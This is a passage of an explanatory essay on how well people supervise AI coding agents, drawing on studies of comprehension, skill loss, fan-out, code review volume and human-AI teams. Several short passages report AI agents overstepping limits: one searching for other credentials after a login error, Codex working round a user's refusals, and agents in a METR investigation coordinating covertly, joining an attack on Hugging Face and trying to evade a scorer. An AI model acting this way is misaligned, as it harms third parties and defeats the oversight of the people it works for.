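Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested how well people understand code that an agent has written for them. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students one of two AI tools for building a website with a variant of noughts and crosses. One was an agent that edited the code directly. The other was a chatbot that offered only general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so students had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Afterwards, both groups answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a particular line changed.

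The agent group built better websites in less time but understood them much less well. The difference in comprehension was more than 0.80 standard deviations (*p* < 0.002), conventionally a large effect. The students then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group started with better code but did only slightly better at extending it, and that lead reversed once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how well the first version worked.

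Comprehension scores also seemed to depend on how students reviewed the agent's edits. Six students who sometimes accepted edits by sending the next prompt averaged 61.5%, while seven who sometimes accepted changes file by file averaged 77.7%. The second group had also done better on a quiz before the experiment, so their careful reviewing may reflect what they already knew. Even this group averaged below the chatbot group, which suggests that people learn less about a program by reading an agent's changes than by writing it.

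The students in the agent group knew that they understood their code less well, but they preferred the agent anyway because it was quick and easy. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar gap among 55 programming students. Immediately after the session, 85% of those who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who used it. In a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. The students without AI worked nearly twice as long on one task, which may partly explain why they remembered more.

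Supervisors rarely need to recall a line of code from memory, and both studies tested students on small programs they had just made. Professional programmers regularly review code that a colleague wrote, and can recover lost knowledge by reading it. But reading takes time, and a user who delegates to save time may put it off until something breaks. By then, they may have to understand months of changes while customers wait.

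### Skill in judging the work

A programmer can also lose, or never gain, the general skill needed to judge an agent's work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners did, so a decline in skill could lower the detection share considerably.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial of how AI help affects learning. They asked 52 Python developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half could use an AI chat assistant that could produce the full solution. All the developers then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

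The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz (*d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.010). The paper reports this as a 17% reduction, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The score gap was widest on debugging questions, perhaps because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them alone. This gap matters for supervision because supervisors need to diagnose errors in code they didn't write.

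Both researchers worked on the study through Anthropic, which has little commercial reason to report that AI harms learning. They also watched recordings of how 24 of the AI users worked:

| How the participant used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
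| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had AI debug or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The table suggests that people can use AI and still learn if they make an effort to understand what it produces. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to work, so more curious people may both ask more questions and learn more. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, the trial's random assignment supports a causal claim about the average effect of AI, but the differences between these patterns are only descriptive.

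AI help doesn't always harm learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews randomised trials across several subjects, including one in which the ChatGPT group scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on an unaided skills test in virtual reality. It is therefore hard to predict how a coding agent will affect learning just because it uses AI. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because users don't have to spend time thinking about what to ask, but their trial didn't test this.

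Shen and Tamkin's study also didn't test Bainbridge's argument that experienced operators lose skills they once had. Its participants were learning something new, and a single session can't show what years of delegation do to an expert. The evidence on experts comes mainly from their own reports. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of practitioners named skill degradation as a challenge, and the same share named reduced understanding of generated code. These answers show that the worry is common, but they don't measure how much skill anyone has lost. In interviews for the same study, 19 of 20 practitioners said they built up their understanding of an unfamiliar task before delegating it.

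Supervising an agent could keep some programming skills in practice, since reading code helps prepare programmers to find errors in it, whereas a driver gets no practice at steering while the car steers. However, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a study of programmers' reports about working with and without AI, suggests that reading code is also becoming less relevant. If programmers stop both writing and reading code, Bainbridge's argument applies fully to them. The risk may be greater for beginners, who could start supervising agents without ever having learned the skills their senior colleagues are afraid of losing.

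### Agents that stop to ask

A supervisor who watches less could still do well if the agent reliably asked for help when it needed help. Coding agents fall between Level 3 cars, which must issue takeover requests, and Level 2 cars, which need not. Claude Code often stops to ask a question, but no standard guarantees that it will do so before it makes a mistake.

In Anthropic's usage study, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), or clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%). Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

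Most of these questions require much less from the user than a takeover request requires from a driver, because the user can answer and let the agent continue. Choosing between two designs also gives the user a reason to think about the program, which approving the next command may not.

The weakness of relying on the agent to ask questions is that it has to recognise when it needs help. An agent that misreads a rule about refunds and doesn't notice will write the wrong code without asking. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A higher rate of questions on hard tasks shows that Claude responds to difficulty in general, but it doesn't show what share of its errors came without a question.

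Agents sometimes carry on even when they have a clear reason to ask. In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, an agent met a login error and searched for other credentials instead of consulting the user. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking but continued the job another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

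An agent that asks good questions could make supervision worse if its user comes to assume that all is well whenever it doesn't ask. The problem would be similar to that of Koopman's car that stops at 999 stop signs in a row. A user who has answered dozens of sensible questions can reasonably expect another before anything serious happens, and so has little reason to be watching when the agent makes a mistake without asking.

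## One supervisor and many agents

A driver supervises one car, but a developer can start ten agents, each on a different job, and within hours have more new code than anyone could read in a day. Even a developer who never becomes complacent has limited time for review, so in this respect software agents are harder to supervise than a partially automated car.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers met this problem when they wanted one person to run several robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) proposed fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is roughly how long the person spends on the robot each time it needs attention.

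fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort

Suppose each agent works for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of review. Fan-out is (30 + 10) ÷ 10, or 4. While one agent works, the developer reviews the other three and gets back to the first just as it finishes.

If the developer cuts each review to 3 minutes, fan-out rises to (30 + 3) ÷ 3, or 11. In eight hours without a break, the developer gets through 160 pieces of work instead of 48. The agents have not improved, so the whole gain comes from shorter reviews.

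Whether this is a real gain depends on what the shorter reviews miss. In Olsen and Goodrich's simplest example, a robot drives towards a target and stops when it meets a tree, so its need for help is obvious. They warn that other failures are harder to see, because a robot may be moving quickly into a dead end. A silent defect in code is also hard to see, and the formula's result is the same whether or not a three-minute review finds it.

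Other changes to the example have less obvious effects:

| Situation | Work | Review | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 min | 10 min | 4 |
| Shorter review | 30 min | 3 min | 11 |
| Shorter review, plus 2 minutes to recall what the agent was doing | 30 min | 5 min | 7 |
| Agent does twice as much per run, and review takes twice as long | 60 min | 20 min | 4 |
| Agent does the same work twice as fast | 15 min | 10 min | 2.5 |

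The last row matters most for software. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can raise neglect time just by slowing the robot down, and neglect time likewise falls when an agent speeds up. A developer who spends 10 minutes on each review can check only 48 pieces of work in eight hours, however fast the agents become.

The extra two minutes in the third row represent what Olsen and Goodrich call context acquisition, the effort of working out a robot's situation after attending to something else. They expected this effort to contribute most to an upper limit on fan-out, regardless of what the robots could do. The added time lowers fan-out most when reviews are short. Adding two minutes to a ten-minute review lowers it only from 4 to 3.5.

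Olsen and Goodrich found that people who trusted a robot less left it alone for less time, so fan-out can rise as a user's trust grows, even if the robot hasn't improved.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood later tested the idea with simulated robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that performance in a search task levelled off at about eight robots per person, but that some other tasks show no such plateau. The figure of eight is therefore not a reliable guide to how many coding agents a person can supervise.

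### Review at a company that doubled its output

Developers usually submit their work as pull requests, sets of changes that a colleague can review before somebody merges them into the shared code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

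The company reached its target in the tenth month. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. The company's own measure, which counts merged pull requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31. AI may not have caused the whole increase, because developers chose when and how much to use the tools. In the main estimate by He and colleagues, the gain associated with AI is a factor of 1.46.

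The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
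| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Individual reviewers seem to have commented on about as many pull requests as before while the total number tripled, so these shares don't necessarily show that reviewers lost interest. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout. If the shares have the same baseline as the total volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, slightly faster than the number of reviewers, while the number with no human review at all rose roughly ninefold.

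A person can read a change carefully and approve it without comment. Even so, this is a different problem from automation complacency, and training people to stay alert wouldn't solve it.

Quality did not visibly collapse when humans reviewed less code. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. In the two weeks after AI-written code was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. If reviewers had previously been stopping many serious, obvious defects, at least one of the last two measures should have worsened.

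Revert counts would miss several other kinds of damage, though. Someone has to notice a defect before they can revert the change that caused it, and people who now read less of the code have fewer chances to notice. Developers may also fix a known defect with a new edit instead of a revert. Code that works today but is hard to change next year causes no reverts either. The follow-up figures cover only fixes by the original author within two weeks, so they would not include a billing error that a customer reports months later. He and colleagues claim only that the data count against a sudden drop in quality.

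The result also has at least two hopeful explanations, which the study can't distinguish between. Automated reviewers may have caught defects that people no longer looked for, or human review may never have caught many defects.

The data come from one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories. They also don't include how many agents a developer ran at once, so they measure the effect of volume rather than of running agents in parallel.

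Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations. Among contributors it calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents, the share of their pull requests that received a formal human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40%. Overall, reviewers looked at AI-written changes less often than at other changes, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for each contributor's output, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it.

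*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, although someone may have read them without leaving a record. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review, and that unreviewed merging of agents' work was becoming less common. Much of the disagreement may arise because the second paper calculated a rate for each project before combining the rates, which kept a few enormous projects from dominating the result.

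The projects that skipped reviews seem to have been selective. They merged 69% of the agents' test changes without review, but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes. This is sensible if mistakes in tests do less harm, but a faulty test can let later defects through.

### Choosing what to review

A supervisor who can't read all of an agent's work could still do well by reading the parts most likely to contain errors. If the errors are concentrated in a third of the work and the supervisor knows which third, the rest needs little attention.

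*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems support this kind of selection. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing for AI developers. The test used 750 medical audits, each with a question about a patient's records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each of 16 systems gave a verdict and stated its confidence. A simple rule then accepted the confident verdicts and sent the rest to a clinician.

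Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But the clinician had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's to show with statistical confidence that human and machine together would be right at least 76% of the time.

The difference came mainly from how well the stated confidence distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. Given one of each, Sonnet 5 would be more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%. Chance would give 50%, so even Sonnet 5's confidence was a weak signal for its supervisor. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and no threshold met the requirement unless the supervisor reviewed everything.

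The exact gap of 96 reviews deserves some caution because the systems state confidence in round numbers. The threshold can therefore move only in steps, and a system may end up with far more review than the target requires. Qwen 3.7 Plus needed almost twice as much review as MiniMax M3 at this target, even though it had the same accuracy and a better signal.

Chatrath and colleagues had no clinicians review the cases and instead assumed that a reviewer would be right 90% of the time, however many cases they had to read. At the chosen threshold, GPT-5.4 no longer meets the 76% requirement if the reviewer's accuracy falls below about 80%, while Sonnet 5 meets it until the reviewer's accuracy falls to about 68%. A system that sends more work to people also depends more on their doing it well, which is a problem if the extra work makes them less accurate.

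The benefit of selection also shrinks as the target rises. Under the same 90% assumption, with a target of 85%, a human had to review more than 90% of each system's cases.

### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

A person who helps several machines on request has a job closer to that of Waymo's remote assistance staff than to that of a Level 2 driver. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reports about 70 of these staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one person for every 43 cars, though some of the cars will have been parked or charging at any given time.

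The staff answer when a car requests information about a situation it can't resolve, rather than watching the cars continuously. The car may use or reject their advice. Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week, so its staff had less than two minutes per ride on average, including any time spent waiting for a request.

We can't calculate the actual fan-out without knowing how often the cars request help. Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose this to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey for its industry report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The ratio will matter more as the fleet grows. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 in October and describes a reported plan to expand it fivefold. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 465 people on duty.

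A waiting car is less safe than a waiting coding agent. Several companies told Markey's office that a car that can't reach its remote staff in time will typically pull over. But a car can also get stuck in a traffic lane. Waymo has a procedure for some American staff to prompt a stopped car to creep out of the lane at 2 mph, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo said it had used this only in training.

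Asking for help doesn't guarantee a good answer, either. In one case the NTSB investigated, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and drove past a school bus with its stop sign extended. Markey's office asks whether a delayed connection gave the assistant an outdated view. Whatever the cause, a person who joins partway through has to understand the situation from what the machine shows them, just as a developer does when the fourth agent in a row asks for a decision.

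The ratio of one person to 43 cars doesn't carry over to coding agents, because Waymo built its cars to recognise when they need assistance, whereas a coding agent may go wrong without asking for it.

### Errors that agents share

Fan-out counts each machine as a separate demand on the supervisor's attention, but agents may also fail together, especially if they are copies of one model with the same instructions.

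Suppose 11 agents write code for different parts of a shop, and each has a 5% chance of handling refunds wrongly. If their errors are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one agent gets refunds wrong, and practically no chance that all of them do. Now suppose the errors are correlated, because there is a 5% chance that the model behind all 11 agents misreads a sentence in their shared instructions. Then there is a 5% chance that all 11 get refunds wrong, and otherwise they all get them right. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, about one for every two batches of 11 agents.

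Some checks are useless when agents make the same errors. A developer who compares how two agents handled refunds and investigates any difference would often find an error that only one of them made. If both made the same error, their results match and the developer is reassured. An AI reviewer built on the same model may miss the error too. That could matter at the company He and colleagues studied, where automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review did, although they don't say whether the AI reviewers used the same models as the agents that wrote the code.

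An error that all the agents share can also be easier to find. A developer who carefully checks only one of the 11 pieces of work will find the error if they can recognise it, and can then look for it in the other ten. If just one agent had made the mistake, the same check would probably have missed it. One thorough review may therefore be more useful than 11 quick ones when errors are correlated.

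Cars of the same model share flaws too. But each Level 2 car has its own driver, so one driver's lapse doesn't affect the other drivers. If one developer supervising 11 agents misunderstands the refund rule, the error affects all 11 reviews.

Direct measurements of how often copies of a model make the same mistake in everyday work are hard to find, but there is clearer evidence of failures caused by shared components. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs by one team of agents and found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of them. The surrounding software then gave a final answer that no agent had produced. People who had labelled these runs earlier mostly blamed one of the other agents. A supervisor who reviewed each run separately could easily have made the same mistake, because the common cause is visible only across runs.

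Agents that can communicate may also spread errors and plans to one another. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of many agents that it meant to keep isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though agents recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their assigned tasks.

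Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. One agent took on the role of coordinator. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had at some point received assignments that traced back to it, often through other agents. The agents also spread a false assumption that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They devoted much of their joint effort to getting around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented.

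This incident shows that reviewing agents one at a time can miss what they are doing together. But it was an extreme case, because OpenAI was deliberately testing hacking and no ordinary user was approving the agents' steps, so we can't tell from it how often a developer's agents would influence one another.

METR's investigators also had more material than they could read themselves in their six days at OpenAI's offices. It included more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' work. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as "often-unreliable".

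## Whether supervised autonomy is worse than either extreme

Whether supervised agents are more dangerous than both manual work and full autonomy depends on how often errors occur, how many are caught and how much work is done.

### A simple model

Adding the number of tasks to the formula from the stop-sign example gives

uncaught errors = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

where *N* is the number of tasks, *p* is the share of tasks in which the agent makes an error, and *d* is the detection share. For now, suppose that no task has more than one error and that every error does equal harm. The numbers in this model are invented for illustration, except for those from a named study.

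If supervision lapses completely, *d* falls to zero and uncaught errors rise from *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) to *N* × *p*. A lapse can therefore multiply uncaught errors by at most 1 ÷ (1 − *d*). For a supervisor who used to catch 95% of errors, that is a factor of 20. The participants studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 39% of silent defects. If they had fixed none, the number left in the code would have risen from 43 to 71, a factor of 1.65.

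A modest gain in an agent's reliability can make up for losing a poor supervisor, because the agent's error rate only has to fall by the share of errors that the supervisor used to catch. An agent that gets 5% of tasks wrong would have to improve to 0.25% to make up for losing a supervisor who caught 95% of its errors, but only to about 3% to make up for losing one who caught about 40%.

Complacency may remove less protection in code review than in driving. A driver who is watching the road will notice nearly every stop sign that the car is about to miss, but even an attentive code reviewer may catch only some of the errors.

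The factor of 1.65 applies only to silent defects. If half of an agent's errors were visible and the supervisor caught all of those, the supervisor would catch about 70% of errors overall, and a complete lapse would multiply uncaught errors by 3.3. But even people who have stopped reviewing tend to notice when a program crashes, so a complete lapse is less likely for visible errors.

### Manual, supervised and unsupervised work

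Suppose a person working without an agent leaves errors in 1.5% of tasks after checking their own work. An early agent makes errors in 5% of tasks, and its wary supervisor catches 60% of them. A later agent makes errors in 1% of tasks, but its supervisor has relaxed and catches 10% of them.

| Arrangement | Tasks | Uncaught errors | Per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without an agent | 1,000 | 15 | 15 |
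| Early agent, wary supervisor | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Better agent, lax supervisor | 1,000 | 9 | 9 |
| Better agent, lax supervisor, more work | 3,000 | 27 | 9 |
| Better agent, no supervisor | 3,000 | 30 | 10 |
| Better agent, no supervisor, automated checks that catch half the errors | 3,000 | 15 | 5 |
| Better agent, lax supervisor, same automated checks | 3,000 | 13.5 | 4.5 |

Supervision gets much worse between the second row and the third, but the agent improves even faster, so uncaught errors fall by more than half. These rows fit the decay claim but not the comparison claim.

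Tripling the work changes the answer only if we count total errors. The lax supervisor now lets through 27 errors, more than the 15 a person would have left in 1,000 tasks by hand. If the extra 2,000 tasks were worth doing, it is fairer to compare errors per task, and that rate is still lower with the agent. If they were mostly unnecessary changes to a working program, its users get 12 more errors for little benefit.

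The table shows the partial-automation trap when only the unsupervised agent gets automated checks. In that comparison, the agent with a lax supervisor leaves 27 errors, while manual work and the unsupervised agent each leave 15. If the supervised agent gets the checks too, it leaves 13.5 errors, the fewest of the three.

That figure assumes the supervisor catches a tenth of the errors the checks miss. If the supervisor only finds errors that the checks would have found anyway, the supervised agent leaves 15 errors, the same as the unsupervised one. With the same agent and the same checks, a supervisor who only removes errors can't make the result worse. In this model, supervised autonomy is therefore the worst of the three only if full autonomy has safeguards that supervised autonomy lacks.

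Fully automated cars do come with additional safeguards, because a Waymo is a different machine from a Level 2 car. Software teams can usually run the same tests whether or not anyone is supervising the agent, but they won't necessarily do so. A team that lets an agent run unattended has a clear reason to write tests and restrict the agent's access, while a team with a supervisor may treat that person as the safeguard. Supervised autonomy could then be worse than either extreme because the team puts less effort into other safeguards, even though each supervisor does some good.

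### Supervisors who introduce errors

A supervisor can also do harm directly by rejecting correct work or "fixing" code that was right. If they spoil a share *b* of the tasks that the agent got right, the formula becomes

uncaught errors = *N* × [*p* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*) × *b*]

In 1,000 tasks, the early agent makes 50 errors and its wary supervisor catches 30. That supervisor does more good than harm if they spoil fewer than 30 of the 950 correct tasks, or about 3%. The better agent makes 10 errors and its lax supervisor catches one, so that supervisor would do more harm than good by spoiling just two of the 990 correct tasks.

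As agents improve, a supervisor has fewer errors to correct and more correct work to spoil. A supervisor who is as careful as before and intervenes just as often could therefore start to do more harm than good.

### A few costly errors

The model's least realistic assumption is that all errors do equal harm. A wrong label on a button does very little harm, while an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a customer database, may do more harm than all the other errors combined.

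Suppose an ordinary error costs £100 to repair and a costly one £5,000. In 3,000 tasks, the better agent makes 30 errors, three of them costly. A person doing the same tasks by hand makes 45 errors, none of them costly.

| Arrangement | Ordinary errors left | Costly errors left | Total errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person without an agent | 45 | 0 | 45 | £4,500 |
| Supervisor who catches 80% of costly errors and no others | 27 | 0.6 | 27.6 | £5,700 |
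| Supervisor who catches 10% of every kind | 24.3 | 2.7 | 27 | £15,930 |
| No supervisor, checks that catch half the ordinary errors | 13.5 | 3 | 16.5 | £16,350 |

The four arrangements rank in opposite orders by damage and by number of errors. The unsupervised agent leaves the fewest errors but does the most damage. The two supervisors let through almost the same number of errors, but the selective one limits the damage to about a third of the other's.

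Manual work becomes cheaper than the agent with the indiscriminate supervisor once a costly error costs more than about £770, which is less than the figure assumed here. The assumption that a person working by hand never makes a costly error is more doubtful, since people also delete databases by accident. If one of the person's 45 errors were costly, manual work would cost £9,400 and the selective supervisor would be the cheapest option.

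The share of all errors that a user catches is therefore a poor measure of supervision. A user who approves nearly everything but reliably stops irreversible mistakes may be supervising well, provided they can tell which actions are irreversible.

### Experiments that combine people and AI

Many experiments have compared people alone, AI alone and the two together, which is the comparison needed to test whether supervised autonomy is worse than either extreme. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means that one group did better by half a standard deviation.

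On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

In the second result, human-AI teams did better on average than people alone, so they were not the worst of the three. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues instead summarise it as teams performing worse on average "than either alone", which would be what the comparison claim predicts.

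When AI alone did better than people alone, the combination scored on average 0.74 standard deviations above people and 0.54 below AI. When people alone did better, the combination outperformed both, scoring on average 0.46 standard deviations above people. In neither case did the combination do worse on average than both people and AI alone, though averages across such varied experiments can hide individual cases where it did.

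One experiment in the analysis shows both patterns. Participants saw an AI's prediction and then made their own decision:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Accepting every AI verdict on the hotel reviews would have given better results, so people must have overruled more correct verdicts than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. If so, supervision may become less useful as agents become more capable than their supervisors, even if the supervisors stay alert.

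These experiments only loosely resemble supervising an agent. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and about 85% of the results came from choices among fixed options. This is more like answering an approval prompt than reviewing a finished program. In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than whichever was stronger alone (*g* = 0.19). That gain was not statistically significant, but it differed significantly from the loss in decision tasks (*g* = −0.27).

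The scores also measure average performance, such as accuracy or quality, so an assistant that slightly improves a thousand answers and makes one catastrophically worse could score very well.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with almost entirely new studies and found a similar result. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

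Fewer than one comparison in ten could therefore show whether including the human helped. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. They describe this as a "sanity check", not a formal test of reliability, so the agents may have made errors that nobody caught.

The newer analysis found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference, but only three of its experiments had assigned separate parts in advance. A person who decides what a program should do and has an agent write it may therefore help more than one who gives a second opinion on the agent's every decision. The evidence is only a correlation, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

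### Agents with and without a supervisor

A few studies have compared supervised and unsupervised agents on the same tasks. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) used 27 tasks on test websites. Its browser agent displayed each proposed step for up to five seconds, then carried it out unless the user objected. The user could also pause the agent, take a few steps by hand and let it continue. This is much like being a Level 2 driver, who has little time to step in and doesn't have to approve anything, except that the website doesn't change while the user thinks.

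Using GPT-4o, the agent completed 48% of the tasks alone and 95% with a person. People without an agent completed 89%. People took an average of 1.1 steps per task with the agent, compared with 9.9 alone. People usually intervened when the agent repeated a useless action or clicked on something obviously wrong, so most of the errors they corrected must have been visible.

The users were three of the researchers, who knew the system well and had good reason to pay attention. The six-point advantage over people alone also amounts to fewer than two of the 27 tasks. I put much more weight on the gap between 48% and 95%.

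*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes tests of the browser agent of the same name, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later used in their review experiments. Language models simulated the user in 162 research tasks. One simulated user had extra information, including a human-written plan for solving the task, and the other ran on a more capable model than the agent's.

| Agent and supervisor | Agent alone | Together | Person alone |
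|---|---|---|---|
| Ou and colleagues, GPT-4o with a person | 48% | 95% | 89% |
| Ou and colleagues, Llama 8B with a person | 4% | 81% | 89% |
| *Magentic-UI*, user with extra information | 30.3% | 51.9% | 92% |
| *Magentic-UI*, user with a more capable model | 30.3% | 42.6% | 92% |

A person supervising an agent did better than the agent alone in every row, so the combination never came last. But it did better than the person alone in only one row. The small Llama model needed so much help that people would have been more successful without it.

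The Magentic-UI agent asked a simulated user with extra information for help in only 10% of tasks. Its success rate still rose by more than 20 percentage points, partly because the user could also correct the plan at the start. In 18% of tasks, the agent gave no final answer and the user supplied one. This accounts for some of the gain, but it doesn't involve detecting the agent's errors.

### Information as well as inspection

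In the simple model, the supervisor looks for errors after the agent has made them. In these studies, supervisors often helped more by giving the agent information it lacked.

In *HAS-Bench*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 397 tasks, including customer service, coding and research planning. Each of five language models worked once alone and once with a simulated user as an equal partner. In one task, a traveller wanted to move to the next day's cheapest economy flights. The agent working alone didn't ask about the cabin and kept the original business-class booking, but when it could ask, it booked economy.

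The partner raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points on average, but the results varied widely. GPT-4.1's success rate in research planning rose from 13% to 67%, while its successes in airline tasks fell from five out of 31 to three. Capable agents could use the answers they got, but weak ones often failed anyway, and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, gained almost nothing.

In a further test, more human involvement helped in coding but made little overall difference in research. The simulated user volunteered relevant information at a fixed point instead of waiting for the agent to ask. As a result, 27 tasks that had failed with the equal partner succeeded, and 13 that had succeeded failed. Coding accounted for 19 of the gains and six of the losses, and research for eight of the gains and seven of the losses. With one run per task, some of these changes may be chance.

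The paper also reports a 26.9-point gain in safety from adding a human partner on 35 tasks that required authorisation, but much of this gain results from how it defined an unsafe run. A run counted as unsafe if the agent carried out a protected action without approval, and an agent with no human partner had nobody to ask. The gain shows that agents often obtained permission when they could, but not that the person granting it would have noticed a harmful request.

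If an agent loses a source of information when its supervisor leaves, its error rate rises. Suppose the better agent makes errors in 2% of tasks without a supervisor, instead of 1% with one. Over 3,000 tasks, the unsupervised agent would make 60 errors, and automated checks that catch half would leave 30. With the lax supervisor, who catches only one error in ten, the agent would make 30 errors and 27 would remain, even without automated checks. A supervisor who catches few errors may therefore still be worth having to answer the agent's questions.

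That requires the agent to ask for help, or the person to notice that the agent needs it. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents in professional software, people could take over at any time while an agent worked in the code editor VSCode. This raised the success rate of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, from 6.7% to 66.7% on one set of tasks. Letting the agents decide when to ask for help had only a limited effect, because they seldom asked.

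Supervision also has drawbacks that a success rate may not capture. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing agents on websites with dark patterns, designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make. Oversight helped somewhat, but people had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, which made them less aware of the manipulation and increased their mental workload. This is closer to the trap than what the other studies found, because supervising itself made the manipulation harder to notice.

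None of these studies tests the conditions where the trap should be worst. The supervisors were the researchers, language models, or people in short experiments. The agents ran largely on models from 2025 or earlier and failed often, so their supervisors had plenty to correct. A proper test would have people supervise a reliable agent for weeks, with a few serious errors planted in its work. It would then compare the resulting harm with the harm when people do the work themselves and when the same agent runs unattended with the same automated checks.

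### Incident reports and the missing miles

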